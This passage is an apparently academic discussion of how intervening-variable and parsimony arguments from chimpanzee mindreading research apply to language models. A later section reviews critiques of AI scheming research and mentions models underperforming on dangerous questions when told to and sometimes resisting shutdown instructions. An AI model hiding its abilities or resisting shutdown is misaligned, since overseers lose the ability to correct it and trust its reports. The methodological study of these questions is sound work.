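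These chimpanzees also never saw the sticks from the competitor's side, whereas the chimpanzees with the boxes had looked through the screen themselves. Karg and colleagues suggest that letting chimpanzees see the competitor's view of the sticks first might help.

### What a new cue adds to the link count

In the experiments with the boxes and the film, the researchers tested only one action for each new cue, so the link count favours a direct rule. The evidence for the variable is that the animal had no good opportunity to learn that rule. This is a stricter form of Fitzpatrick's argument about clear barriers, because the researchers controlled what the animals could learn about the new cue. The argument counts against a list of learned cues, but an abstraction such as "blocks the line" could explain the same success.

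*Snipping or Editing?* describes a way to test whether a chimpanzee links two kinds of experience to the same variable. The chimpanzee would learn about one set of goggles by wearing them, and about another by watching wearers bump into walls. If it links both sets to one variable, it should treat opaque goggles of either kind alike. If it can only learn rules from watching others, it should respond correctly only to the second set. Andrews expects that a behaviour-reader could respond correctly to both sets, for the reason she gave in 2005.

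Karg and colleagues' masks and boxes come closer to a full test than they seem to, because all but one of the chimpanzees in the second experiment had also taken part in the first. Two of the four possible combinations of cue and action are missing:

| What the chimpanzee had looked through | Effect on following gaze | Effect on stealing food |
|---|---|---|
| Face mask | None found | No test |
| Box lid | No test | Small preference for the opaque box |

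If a single intervening variable connects both cues to both actions, the products of the effects along the two diagonals must be equal. The masks had no effect on gaze-following, so the product along that diagonal is zero, and at least one of the two untested effects (lids on gaze-following and masks on stealing) should also be zero. If chimpanzees follow gaze by reflex, the lids won't affect gaze-following, but the masks should affect stealing. If the chimpanzees never learned what the masks do, the masks won't affect stealing, but the lids could affect gaze-following. If experiments found both effects, a single variable couldn't explain the results.

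## When fewer links count as evidence

Even when an intervening variable needs fewer links than separate rules, that alone doesn't show that the animal has one. The argument also needs a reason to think that the simpler account is closer to the truth. A psychologist may find it simpler to say that a chimpanzee understands what its rival sees, but that doesn't mean that understanding this is simpler for the chimpanzee than following separate rules.

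In 1998, Heyes argued that neither kind of economy can settle whether apes read minds. Premack and Woodruff had suggested that an ape could only be a mentalist, because it isn't intelligent enough to be a behaviourist. Heyes replied that nobody had defined or measured intelligence or simplicity in a way that allowed the comparison. The word "behaviourist" also makes the alternative sound harder than it is. A chimpanzee that responds to faces and doors needn't know anything about how it does so, whereas a mindreader needs ideas about what causes behaviour. Even if mindreading were simpler for the ape, someone would still have to show that simpler processes are more likely than complex ones in this domain.

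Heyes also rejects the argument that attributing beliefs is more economical for the scientist. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had recommended that field researchers describe animals as if they had beliefs and desires, because such descriptions are easy to use and give useful clues to whoever models the underlying processes. Heyes points out that this advice about how to describe animals gives no reason to think the descriptions are the right explanation. What seems simple also depends on training, since someone who knows associative learning theory well may find it easier to apply than talk of beliefs.

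Heyes (1998) added that each argument can be reversed, because mindreading requires an extra layer of representation in the ape, and explanations without it start from assumptions that scientists have stated more clearly. She concluded that the field needed better experiments. Seventeen years later, in *Animal mindreading* (2015), she still found nothing like a consensus about whether any animal can attribute any mental state.

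Both sides of the debate over chimpanzee minds appealed to simplicity. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, objected to behavioural rules that each cover only a few results, while Povinelli and Vonk objected to adding a mental state that the results don't require. Sober observes that they drew opposite conclusions from the same principle. He agrees with Heyes that simplicity is not evidence in itself, but thinks it sometimes accompanies something that is evidence.

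Sober rejects the argument that a chimpanzee is more likely to read only behaviour because a mindreader must read behaviour too. That overlap shows only that the claim that a chimpanzee reads at least behaviour can never be less probable than the claim that it reads behaviour and minds, just as, in Sober's example, a basket is always at least as likely to contain at least one apple as at least two. But the dispute is between a chimpanzee that reads only behaviour and one that also reads minds, which is like asking whether the basket holds exactly one apple or exactly two. Probability theory doesn't determine which is likelier. A survey showing that few species read minds would be relevant, but nobody has one.

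### Two parameters or six

Sober's 2009 proposal borrows a method from statistics. A model contains parameters, which are numbers that a researcher adjusts to fit the data. Adding parameters to a model never makes its best fit worse, and usually improves it, partly because the extra numbers fit accidents in the data that won't happen again. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proved a theorem in the 1970s that corrects for this. Under fairly general assumptions, one can estimate how well a model will predict new data of the same kind from

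score = log-likelihood − number of parameters.

The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the existing data when its parameters have their best-fitting values.

Sober illustrates this with a kettle. Someone measures its temperature and pressure many times, in two batches, and can fit either one straight line to all the data or a separate line to each batch. One line has three parameters (slope, height and amount of measurement error), and two lines have six. The two lines will fit better, but they score higher than the single line only if they improve the log-likelihood by more than three units.

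He treats the food competitions of 2000 and 2001 in the same way. His mindreading model has two parameters, the probabilities that a subordinate takes food it believes the dominant hasn't seen and food it believes the dominant has seen. His behaviour-reading model has six, with a separate pair of probabilities for opaque barriers, for clear barriers and for whether the dominant was present when the food was put down. The behaviour-reading model has four more parameters, so its log-likelihood has to be more than four units higher, which means it must make the data more than about 55 times as probable (*e*⁴ ≈ 55).

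Sober doesn't work out the scores, but invented figures show how the comparison goes. Suppose that there are fifty trials in each condition:

| Condition | Trials on which the subordinate takes the food | Best fit of the mindreading model |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque barrier | 32 | 30 |
| Dominant absent | 28 | 30 |
| Clear barrier | 22 | 20 |
| Food in the open, compared with opaque barrier | 20 | 20 |
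| Food in the open, compared with clear barrier | 18 | 20 |
| Dominant present | 20 | 20 |

The behaviour-reading model can match all six results exactly, but this improves its log-likelihood by only about 0.7, so the comparison clearly favours the mindreading model. If subordinates had taken the food behind the clear barrier on 35 trials instead of 22, the improvement would have been about 8 units, and the comparison would have favoured the behaviour-reading model.

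Sober's method has advantages over counting links. It sets how much better a complicated explanation must fit before anyone should prefer it, and it can favour either side. It also gives no special preference to explanations that use lower mental abilities. Many researchers follow a rule, which goes back to the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan in 1894, of not crediting an animal with a higher ability when a lower one would explain what it does. Sober's method instead counts a model's parameters, whatever they describe, so a model that includes ideas about seeing can be the simpler one.

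To apply it, Sober has to assume that the circumstances of the experiment, together with the chimpanzee's other mental states, fix what the chimpanzee believes. Suppose subordinates take food behind an opaque barrier 60% of the time. Perhaps the barrier always makes them believe the dominant hasn't seen the food, and they act on this belief 60% of the time. Or perhaps the barrier produces the belief 75% of the time, and they take the food 80% of the time when they have the belief and never when they don't. Both give 60%, so the data can't determine the two probabilities separately. Sober says he can't see how to avoid the assumption.

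A high score is also a reason to expect a model to predict well, which is different from a reason to think it is true. Sober stresses that a model known to be false can be expected to predict better than a true one if the true one has too many parameters for the available data. He also thinks the score estimates how close the fitted model is to the truth. But this closeness concerns the probabilities the model assigns to chimpanzees' behavior, and two models can assign the same probabilities while attributing different thoughts to chimpanzees.

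This happens with direct line of gaze. Suppose the subordinate's only relevant belief is about whether the dominant has had an unobstructed line of gaze to the food in its present place. This model also needs two parameters, one for yes and one for no. It sorts the six conditions into the same two groups as the mindreading model, so it has the same best fit and score, and the mindreading model loses its advantage. More experiments wouldn't restore that advantage. With ten pairs of conditions, a model with separate probabilities would have twenty parameters and would have to fit better by more than 18 units, but the line-of-gaze model would still need only two parameters.

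*Snipping or Editing?* makes the same point about line of gaze, and *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* also concludes that Sober's approach doesn't answer the logical problem. Sober had said that it didn't matter to him whether his six-parameter model was the best one available to a behaviour-reader. In his 2015 book, *Ockham's Razors*, he no longer considered the mindreading hypothesis more parsimonious. He counted an extra parameter against it, though he allowed that it unifies more of the results.

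### Chains and forks

Whether a hidden variable makes any difference to the data depends on its place in the causal model. Suppose an experimenter records only how often a barrier leads a subordinate to take food. The barrier might have this effect directly, through a belief about what the dominant will do, or through that belief and another about what the dominant sees. Sober points out that the recorded frequency can't distinguish these three causal chains, since each could produce any frequency.

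Two responses can make a difference, because the explanation then forks, running from the stimulus to each response either directly or through an intervening variable. Sober first proposed testing for intervening variables in *Black box inference* (1998), which applied the test to a conditioning experiment and to chimpanzees' theory of mind.

The test relies on screening off. If a salt injection makes a rat drink and press a bar for water through two separate links, the injection screens off drinking from pressing, which means that an experimenter who knows about the injection learns nothing more about whether the rat will press the bar from seeing it drink. If the injection works through thirst, drinking is evidence that the rat will also press the bar, because it suggests that the injection made the rat thirsty this time.

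Imagine that the injection makes the rat thirsty half the time. When thirsty, it drinks with probability 0.9 and presses the bar with probability 0.9. When it isn't thirsty, each probability is 0.1. Either way, each response happens half the time overall, so neither response by itself gives any sign of thirst. The combinations do:

| What the rat does after the injection | Through thirst | Through two separate links |
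|---|---|---|
| Drinks and presses | 41% | 25% |
| Only drinks | 9% | 25% |
| Only presses | 9% | 25% |
| Neither | 41% | 25% |

If thirst drives both responses, they occur together 41% of the time, which is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 (when the rat is thirsty) plus 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 (when it isn't). With separate links, they would occur together 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. An experimenter who finds 41% therefore has reason to include thirst, even though it adds a link.

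More generally, let *s* be the probability that the stimulus produces the state, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the amounts by which the state raises the probabilities of the two responses. Both responses then occur together more often than they would if they were independent, by

*s*(1 − *s*)*d*₁*d*₂.

In the example this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16, the gap between 41% and 25%. If the injection always made the rat thirsty, *s* would be 1 and the gap would be zero. The rat would both drink and press the bar 81% of the time, the same as if the two responses were independent and each had probability 0.9. Thirst would still cause both responses, but these frequencies would not show it.

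This makes it hard to use both of Sober's methods on the same experiment. When he counted parameters in 2009, he assumed that the circumstances determine what the chimpanzee believes. If they do, the two responses won't be correlated once the experimenter controls for the circumstances, and the fork test can't detect the belief. The test needs a stimulus that produces the belief on only some trials.

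### Tunnels and noisy doors

Sober built such a test for chimpanzees by combining two experiments from Melis, Call and Tomasello (2006), *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) conceal visual and auditory information from others*. In the first, chimpanzees stealing food from a human preferred to reach through an opaque tunnel rather than a clear one. In the second, both tunnels were clear and the human was looking away, but one tunnel made a loud noise when the chimpanzee opened it, and chimpanzees preferred the silent one.

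Sober proposes giving the same chimpanzee both choices in quick succession. A mindreader that has just thought about whether the human can see its arm should be more likely to think about whether she can hear the door. If it chooses the opaque tunnel, it should therefore be more likely to choose the silent door. A behaviour-reader might have learned separately that opaque things and silence go with successful stealing. Its two choices should be independent, given the tunnels and doors on offer.

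A chimpanzee that tracks lines of gaze and has a separate rule about noise has no reason to apply both on the same trials. Finding that chimpanzees do apply both on the same trials would therefore count against this explanation, which counting parameters could not rule out.

But the correlation could be very hard to find. *Snipping or Editing?* describes the preferences as overwhelming, whereas Karg and colleagues compared the preference for the opaque tunnel to their own result of about 56% with boxes. Suppose that a chimpanzee thinks about being noticed half the time, and that it picks the concealed option 62% of the time when it does and 50% when it doesn't. It would then pick the concealed option 56% of the time in each task and 31.7% of the time in both. If the choices were independent, the second figure would be 31.4%. An experimenter would need about 37,000 pairs of choices to have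 an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual standard. The number falls to about 700 if the thought occurs on only 12% of trials but always leads to concealment. Either way, the test would work much better with a task in which chimpanzees have a strong preference.

Experimenters would also have to look for the correlation within each animal. Suppose half of the chimpanzees have learned both rules well and make the right choice in each task with probability 0.9, while the other half have learned neither and choose correctly with probability 0.1. If the experimenters pool all the animals' choices, both choices will be right 41% of the time, just as with the thirsty rat, although no chimpanzee has a state connecting the two tasks.

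Sober discusses a 2006 study in which pooling matters. The study concluded from the combined data that chimpanzees don't care whether others get food, yet two of its six animals showed possible signs of caring. He thinks one model may be better for predicting the group and another for predicting an individual. The individual data are relevant to a claim about what goes on inside one chimpanzee, rather than the combined data.

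Even within one animal, the two choices might be correlated because the chimpanzee is alert on some trials and distracted on others. A third task, such as choosing the larger of two pieces of food with nobody watching, could help test this. If alertness were the whole explanation, success in that task should also be correlated with choosing the opaque tunnel and the silent door. If the tunnel and door choices were still correlated on trials where the chimpanzee had picked the larger piece, alertness would be a less likely explanation.

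### A fork without a mental state

In *Snipping or Editing?*, Kristin Andrews replies that a non-mental idea of "detection", which groups being seen with being heard, would also connect the two tasks. A chimpanzee might use this idea on some trials and not on others. Its choices of the opaque tunnel and the silent door would then be correlated, just as a mindreader's would. The behaviour-reading explanation would therefore have the same fork structure as the mindreading one, so finding the correlation wouldn't distinguish them.

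Sober assumes in his argument that only a mindreader could connect seeing with hearing. Andrews replies that the mindreader must have learned that a rival behaves similarly whether it sees or hears something, and that a behaviour-reader living in the same group has had the same opportunities to learn this. She thinks supporters of both hypotheses state them too vaguely to yield different predictions about screening off. She says Sober accepts that the hypotheses would be empirically indistinguishable if the behaviour-reader also connected the tasks.

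This objection is right about what the correlation can establish, but the experiment is still useful. If a well-designed version found no correlation within individual animals, that would count against "detection" as much as against any mental idea that covers both senses. A positive result would show that the animal has something more general than separate rules for tunnels and doors. Critics would then have to defend "detection" in particular as a non-mental idea.

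Andrews also considers a fork whose two responses are predicting behaviour and explaining it by mental states. Since Povinelli's reinterpretation hypothesis treats mental states mainly as a way of explaining behaviour, not of predicting it, an experimenter could test whether the two responses go together. Chimpanzees can't say why they think somebody did something, so the test would work only with children who can talk.

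In the end she doubts that the two hypotheses are distinct. Povinelli and Vonk grant chimpanzees such rich behavioural knowledge that, in some cases, she thinks it is knowledge of mental states. Her title refers to this. Both explanations contain an intervening variable, although Povinelli and Vonk seem to snip it out, and the mindreading hypothesis only edits what that variable is about.

### Economy for the chimpanzee

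*Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models*, by the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, applies Akaike's idea to the chimpanzee instead of the scientist. A chimpanzee also has to predict new events from limited data. If it keeps a separate rule for every circumstance, it has to learn each rule from the few times that circumstance arose, and some of what it learns will reflect coincidences. A chimpanzee with a simpler model can learn from all of those occasions together. Clatterbuck argues that mindreading models therefore have an adaptive advantage.

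Suppose rivals go for food hidden behind a barrier 30% of the time, and for food hidden while they were away 10% of the time. One chimpanzee estimates the two probabilities separately. Another treats both as cases of "hasn't seen it" and makes a single estimate, which will be about 20%. The second chimpanzee's estimate will be wrong for both cases however much it learns, but will vary less by chance because it uses twice as many occasions.

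If each chimpanzee has met each circumstance *n* times, the average squared error of its estimates is:

- 0.15/*n* with separate rules
- 0.01 + 0.075/*n* with a single category

The 0.01 is the error added by ignoring a real difference of ten percentage points on either side of the average. With four occasions of each kind, the total error is about 0.038 for the chimpanzee with separate rules and 0.029 for the one with a single category. The single category predicts better up to seven occasions of each kind, and separate rules predict better from the eighth.

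The proposal partly meets Heyes's demand for a reason to expect the simpler process in this case. Chimpanzees meet rivals in many different circumstances, most of them infrequently, and wrong predictions lose them food or get them attacked. Under those conditions, natural selection could favour a way of pooling experience. Akaike's theorem covers only new instances of familiar circumstances, but a general category may also help with unfamiliar ones if the chimpanzee can tell whether they belong to it.

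An advantage doesn't guarantee that the ability evolved, since its disadvantages may have been greater or the right mutations may never have occurred. Clatterbuck also presents her argument as an answer to the logical problem, and it is a good answer if the behaviour-reader uses many separate rules. However, a chimpanzee that classed both circumstances as "no line of gaze to the food" would pool exactly the same occasions and predict equally well. The argument would favour mindreading over this alternative only if the mental category grouped circumstances that line of gaze separates, and competitors behaved similarly enough in those circumstances for pooling to improve prediction.

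## How the argument carries over to language models

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It calculates a probability for each word that might come next, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program adjusts these numbers to raise the probabilities of the words that actually come next in a vast amount of text. Developers then train the network further, partly on people's ratings of its replies, to answer questions and carry out requests.

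To apply Whiten's argument to a language model, one can treat prompts as the stimuli and what the model writes as the responses. Prompts can raise the same subject in different wordings, languages and formats, and responses include statements, inferences, choices and code. An intervening variable would be a state inside the network through which many different prompts affect many different responses.

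As in the animal research, the intervening variable could be the model's own state or could represent someone else's. A model that answers many kinds of questions as if a clinic closes on Tuesdays may itself believe this, just as Miller's rat was itself thirsty. If the model's choices all favour one outcome, it may have a goal. A model that predicts where a character in a story will look for his book may represent the character's belief, much as a subordinate chimpanzee may represent what a dominant one has seen.

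A language model that tracks only where things are can easily be mistaken for one that tracks what a character believes. Three philosophers raised this problem about animals in 1978, in response to Premack and Woodruff, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) recounts. When two animals know the same thing, one can predict what the other will do from its own knowledge, without attributing any knowledge to the other. Similarly, a model that tracks only where a book is will correctly predict where a well-informed character will look for it, and will go wrong only when the character is mistaken about where it is.

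### Sixty links or seventeen

No published author seems to have counted links for a language model as Whiten did for a primate, so this example extends his argument. Suppose a clinic in a small town closes on Tuesdays. A user can mention the clinic in three languages (English, French or Chinese) and four formats (a question, an email, a table or a list of notes), which makes twelve ways to mention it. The model can use the closing day in five ways. It can state the day, infer that someone who went on a Tuesday found the door locked, choose a date for an appointment, write booking software that blocks Tuesdays, or correct a leaflet that gives the wrong day.

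Connecting each of the 12 ways of raising the subject to each of the 5 uses takes 12 × 5 = 60 links. With an intervening variable, "closes on Tuesdays", it takes 12 + 5 = 17. A small change to the diagram would not reverse this saving of 43 links. The variable would also restrict what the model can do, since the measured effects would have to satisfy 11 × 4 = 44 equations.

Now suppose that the clinic starts closing on Thursdays instead. A developer trains the model on the new day, using only questions in English and only answers that state the day. How far the change spreads depends on what the training alters:

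| What the training alters | Combinations that change, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| A separate link from English questions to stating the day | 1 |
| The link from English questions to the variable | 5 |
| The link from the variable to stating the day | 12 |
| The day stored in the variable | 60 |

If the model has only separate links, training it on one wording will make it answer an English question with "Thursday", but it will still write software that blocks Tuesdays. If it has an intervening variable and the training alters that variable's content, the new day will also appear in the four uses the developer never trained, including the French tables and the Chinese emails. This is the same kind of test as the one in which a chimpanzee learns to associate a buzzer with a covered window.

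Even with an intervening variable, a change may not spread to every use, as the third row shows. The model might say in every language that the clinic closes on Thursdays but still book appointments for Thursdays. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar "knowing-doing gap", in which what models say sometimes doesn't match what they do as agents. But some training does spread to several kinds of behaviour. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), the training affected both how often models answered "I don't know" and how large a share they claimed in a negotiation.

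A change could also spread without an intervening variable, because neural networks tend to treat similar inputs similarly. Training on English questions might also alter the separate links for English emails. If similarity alone explains the spread, the effect should weaken as prompts become less like those used in training. The developer should also check that the model still gives the old closing days for other clinics, since it may just have learned to say "Thursday" more often.

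### More text than an animal's experience

Part of the case against separate rules in chimpanzees was that the animals had had no chance to learn them. This is less convincing for a language model. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from more than 200 billion words, about 2,000 times as many as a child encounters by age ten. For a famous fact, such as the capital of France, the training text may well contain examples of all sixty combinations.

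A model with so many examples also gains less from pooling them. In the earlier comparison of two chimpanzees, the one with a single category predicted better only when there were seven or fewer occasions of each kind. A language model may have seen thousands of examples of each way of using a famous fact, but perhaps only one mention of a small-town clinic. The argument for an intervening variable is therefore stronger for obscure facts, and strongest for invented facts that the model has seen in only one wording.

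Developers can also add links after a test has exposed a failure. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, call this "training away". New test items become training material, so the next version of the model looks more sophisticated but still works the same way. Fletcher and Carruthers complained that sceptics about chimpanzees add a new behavioural rule to their explanations after each experiment, whereas the developer of a language model can add the new rule to the model being tested.

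Hu and colleagues compare this to an engineer who hears about the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises its reflection by touching a red dot on its own forehead. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes, but a single link from one stimulus to one response is enough to explain its success.

Experimenters can make such links less likely by inventing their materials, as Trott and colleagues did with their stories. But a new story can still follow a familiar pattern, so it's better to test a combination of cue and use that is unlikely to appear in the model's training text. When a developer publishes that text, researchers can search it for the combination, which isn't possible with chimpanzees because nobody has a comparable record of a chimpanzee's life.

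### Fixed networks and fixed prompts

A chimpanzee that needs fewer links has less to learn and remember, but a language model's developers choose its number of parameters before training, and that number stays the same whether the network uses 17 links for the clinic or 60. An observer's short description therefore needn't match anything simple inside the network. Sober's score can't show whether it does, because it counts the parameters in the researcher's explanation. An explanation with two parameters might predict the answers of a network with 175 billion, the size of GPT-3.

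There may still be some pressure to use fewer links, because the same parameters have to serve for millions of facts. A network that uses 60 links for each fact has room for fewer facts. GPT-3 learned from more words than it has parameters, so it couldn't have kept a separate parameter for every word. But this doesn't show how much sharing there is for any particular fact.

Sober's fork test, which looks for correlated responses, needs a stimulus that produces the inner state only sometimes. A language model given the same prompt twice computes essentially the same activations, which are the numbers inside the network as it processes an input. Chance normally enters only afterwards, when a program picks each word according to the probabilities the network calculated. The probability *s* that the prompt produces the state is therefore either 0 or 1, so the correlation given by the earlier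 formula, *s*(1 − *s*)*d*₁*d*₂, is zero even if one state drives both responses.

One way around this is to train many copies of a network from different random starting points and see whether the copies that state the closing day correctly also write correct software. But a copy that has learned more overall will do better at both tasks. Pooling well-trained and untrained chimpanzees creates the same problem.

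Another way is to let the model reason in writing before it answers. Because chance affects each word, one prompt can lead to different lines of reasoning and different conclusions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about questions such as whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf. For each case, they sampled five pieces of reasoning and, after each one, asked the model several times for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them.

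Unlike with animals, experimenters can make two copies of a language model when it finishes reasoning and ask each a different question, so that neither answer influences the other. A correlation between the answers might still have a simple explanation. If the reasoning includes the sentence "this player is probably lying", that sentence could influence each answer directly and produce the correlation without an intervening variable.

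Smolin and Wilder's main test comes closer to Whiten's argument than any other published work. They asked language models for sixteen judgements and decisions about each case, and tried to predict some of the answers from a single number inferred from the others. They interpret this number as a degree of belief. In their statistical model, once the number is known, the answers provide no further information about one another. This approach worked well for the most capable language models.

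All sixteen prompts about a case contain the same description, such as an account of a patient's health. The number could therefore summarise the description instead of measuring a state of the language model, just as a line of gaze could replace an idea of seeing in an explanation of a chimpanzee's behaviour. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their predictions and still deny that the model has beliefs. The model's answers about different patients also can't show whether it reaches each answer from the description by a separate route.

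### Counting routes inside the network

To find out how many routes there are, researchers can record activations while a model processes one prompt and copy some of them into a run on another prompt. Suppose a second clinic closes on Fridays. A researcher could copy activations from a run about the second clinic into the same place in a run about the first.

If the model then treats Friday as the first clinic's closing day in all sixty combinations, there is good evidence that this place carries the information for all of them. If the copy affects only English questions, the researcher has to look for other places that affect the rest. The researcher can then measure the number of routes instead of arguing from simplicity that the network probably has few.

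Researchers have already changed models' answers in this way. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), swapping activations between versions of a story changed the model's answer about what a character believed. A single shared place isn't always the full explanation, though. According to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), models can use the same place for what is true and for what somebody believes, and keep the two apart by the route they use to reach it.

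Copying too much makes the test worthless. The network calculates in layers, and each layer uses the results of the one before. If a researcher copied all the activations in one layer, they would carry over everything about the other prompt, and all sixty combinations would change even in a network with sixty separate links. The copied part must therefore be small, and it should change the closing day without changing other facts, such as the clinic's address.

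### The logical problem in stories

Trott and colleagues gave GPT-3 stories in which Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket, either while he watches or while he is away. GPT-3 had to complete a sentence about where Sean goes to get the book, and it performed well above chance, though worse than people. The researchers explicitly discuss the logical problem, noting that such a result needn't show that the model represents Sean's belief, just as a chimpanzee might respond only to observable regularities.

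Behaviour-reading alone can easily explain success on this task. The model could have learned that characters look for an object where it was when they were last present. "Present when the object last moved" is a behavioural abstraction, almost the same one that Povinelli and Vonk used to explain the results of trials in which the dominant chimpanzee was replaced.

Trott and colleagues recommend Halina's strategy of using many experiments with different kinds of cue. This would make it harder to find one abstraction that fits all the results, but a language model may have learned many more abstractions than an ape. Researchers would learn more if they also used unfamiliar cues and changed the model's activations.

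A language model might also have several intervening variables, each for a limited range of situations. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested GPT-4o in two settings. In one, a character chooses between fruit in a nearby box and fruit in a basket across the room. In the other, a character chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. Each combination of beliefs and desires in one setting has a counterpart in the other, but GPT-4o's predictions in the first were only a moderate guide to its predictions in the second. GPT-4o might still have had a separate, narrower model of the mind for each setting. To test this, Muchovej and colleagues checked whether its predictions of what a character would do fitted its inferences about what the character believed and wanted. They did not fit reliably in either setting,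 which counts against the narrower models too.

However, the comparison between the settings is weaker evidence than it seems, because the settings may not be fully equivalent. If GPT-4o treated a long wait as less of a deterrent than a walk across the room, its predictions should differ between the settings even if it represented beliefs the same way in both. The tested version also dates from May 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

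A model can also fail because it misunderstands a cue, even if it represents beliefs well. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a transparent bag. A model that has learned only from text has never seen one, and may not work out that a character can see what is inside. Its mistake would then be in the link from the bag to "has seen it". The philosopher Justin Tiehen would reject the whole inquiry. He argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* that language models can't learn causal relations, and that a theory of mind is a causal theory. The first premise is empirical, and testing whether one internal state affects many predictions would be relevant to it.

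### Lessons from research on apes

*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) calls for a science of AI that borrows its methods from research on animals. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute draw a more critical lesson in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on whether AI systems are "scheming", meaning covertly and strategically pursuing goals their developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

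Those attempts seemed to go well at first. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. But the psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim may have produced many of his longer sequences because he had learned that making lots of signs brought food or tickling.

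Summerfield and colleagues criticise research on scheming for relying on anecdotes, omitting control conditions, lacking a clear theory and describing results in mental terms without justification. In one experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. The researchers warned that models might hide their abilities, but this model might just have been following instructions.

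Their complaint about theory is the closest to Whiten's argument. In a typical experiment, researchers give a model one goal, hint at another, and record whether it does something harmful. They say that whether this counts as scheming depends on the "latent variables" behind the model's choice between the goals, and that researchers seldom specify these variables. Such an experiment has only one stimulus and one response, so positing a hidden goal takes two links, from stimulus to goal and from goal to response, where one would do.

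In some experiments, models sometimes resist an instruction to shut down. As a control, researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also inform it that another is better. If the model wavers just as much about desserts, "has conflicting instructions" explains both results, and researchers don't need to posit a goal of staying switched on. To support the claim that the model has such a goal, they would need to vary how it learns of the shutdown and what it could do about it, and find a pattern that doesn't appear in the dessert version.

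One researcher who had worked on several of the criticised experiments largely agreed that controls matter, at least for claims about how likely a model is to misbehave. But he argued that they matter less for disproving that a model always follows its developer's rules, because a single clear violation can be enough. This is a fair defence of those experiments, although a single violation is very weak evidence for an intervening variable.

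The sharper disagreement is about whether to describe language models in mental terms. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anybody. The researcher replied that this is a reason to use mental terms, because they describe the character. For most users, he added, that character is the default assistant. Another commentator pointed out that strategic deception can't be defined without mentioning beliefs, because the deceiver tries to make somebody believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Summerfield and colleagues accept a similar definition, but want experiments to show that the model keeps an accurate representation of the truth while it misleads.

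An intervening variable in a chimpanzee is a state of one animal, but a language model, like an actor, can play many characters, so a goal that links many prompts to many choices in one character may be absent in another. Researchers could test for this by repeating the same prompts while asking the model to play different roles. If a variable affected the model's choices only when it played the assistant, it would predict the assistant's behavior better than the network's behavior in general.

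## What would make a shared variable a belief or a goal

A state inside a network can connect many prompts to many responses without being a belief or a goal. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activations in the company's language model, Claude, that appeared when the model processed a mention or a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified the pattern, the model talked about the bridge constantly. The pattern is an intervening variable, since it connects various texts and images to various remarks, but it represents only a topic, which is different from a belief that the bridge is long or a desire to cross it.

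Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses this research and explains why identifying a topic in a network is not enough to identify a belief or a goal. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network could be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Even if it represents a complete proposition, such as that a war has begun, the system could take the proposition to be true or be trying to make it true.

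The researchers also found a pattern that was active when the model was sycophantic. Chalmers notes that a system can be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy, so this variable may be a style. A variable could also stand for a category of text, such as statements that are easy to check online. Counting links doesn't distinguish any of these from a belief.

### Cows and the evidence for cows

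The problem of distal content is the difficulty of saying why a state represents a distant thing and not the nearer evidence for it. Buckner imagines a horse in a cow costume, with moos coming from a hidden loudspeaker and a smell of manure. People would take it for a cow. The mental state that supposedly represents cows therefore tracks cow-like looks, sounds and smells more closely than it tracks cows, and a sceptic could argue that nobody represents cows at all. Buckner thinks the logical problem about chimpanzees is the same problem, with seeing as the distant thing and line of gaze as the nearer evidence.

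A model that learns only from text has the same difficulty with every subject. Its state for the clinic's closing day depends on sentences about the clinic, so if a leaflet gives the wrong day, the state will be wrong. A person who reads the leaflet will also have the day wrong, but that person still has a belief about the clinic.

Buckner adapts an answer that the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed in 1986, based on how a state's links to the evidence change through learning. Someone who has been fooled by the horse may start checking for udders, and someone who has missed a silent cow in the fog may start looking for hoofprints. The state represents cows if its owner can notice such errors and correct them in ways that tend to improve cow detection, even if it never becomes perfect. This also explains why the person picked up those particular cues, which a list of the cues can't do.

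Whether a shared variable is a belief or a goal depends on what the learner needs. Buckner argues that a chimpanzee needs to follow a rival's line of gaze only because it is evidence of what the rival sees, since a rival that sees the chimpanzee take food may attack it. He contrasts this with how chimpanzees choose stones for cracking nuts. They seem to choose by weight, but Povinelli thinks they represent only the effort of lifting. Buckner admits that his argument is weaker here, because effort matters to a chimpanzee in its own right.

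Buckner doesn't apply this contrast to language models, but it is useful there. For a model trained only to predict text, the wording of a sentence is more like the effort than the line of gaze, because the training rewards predicting the wording. Facts about the clinic matter only if they help the model predict that wording. If developers then train the model on whether the software it writes runs or the bookings it makes work, the facts matter more directly.

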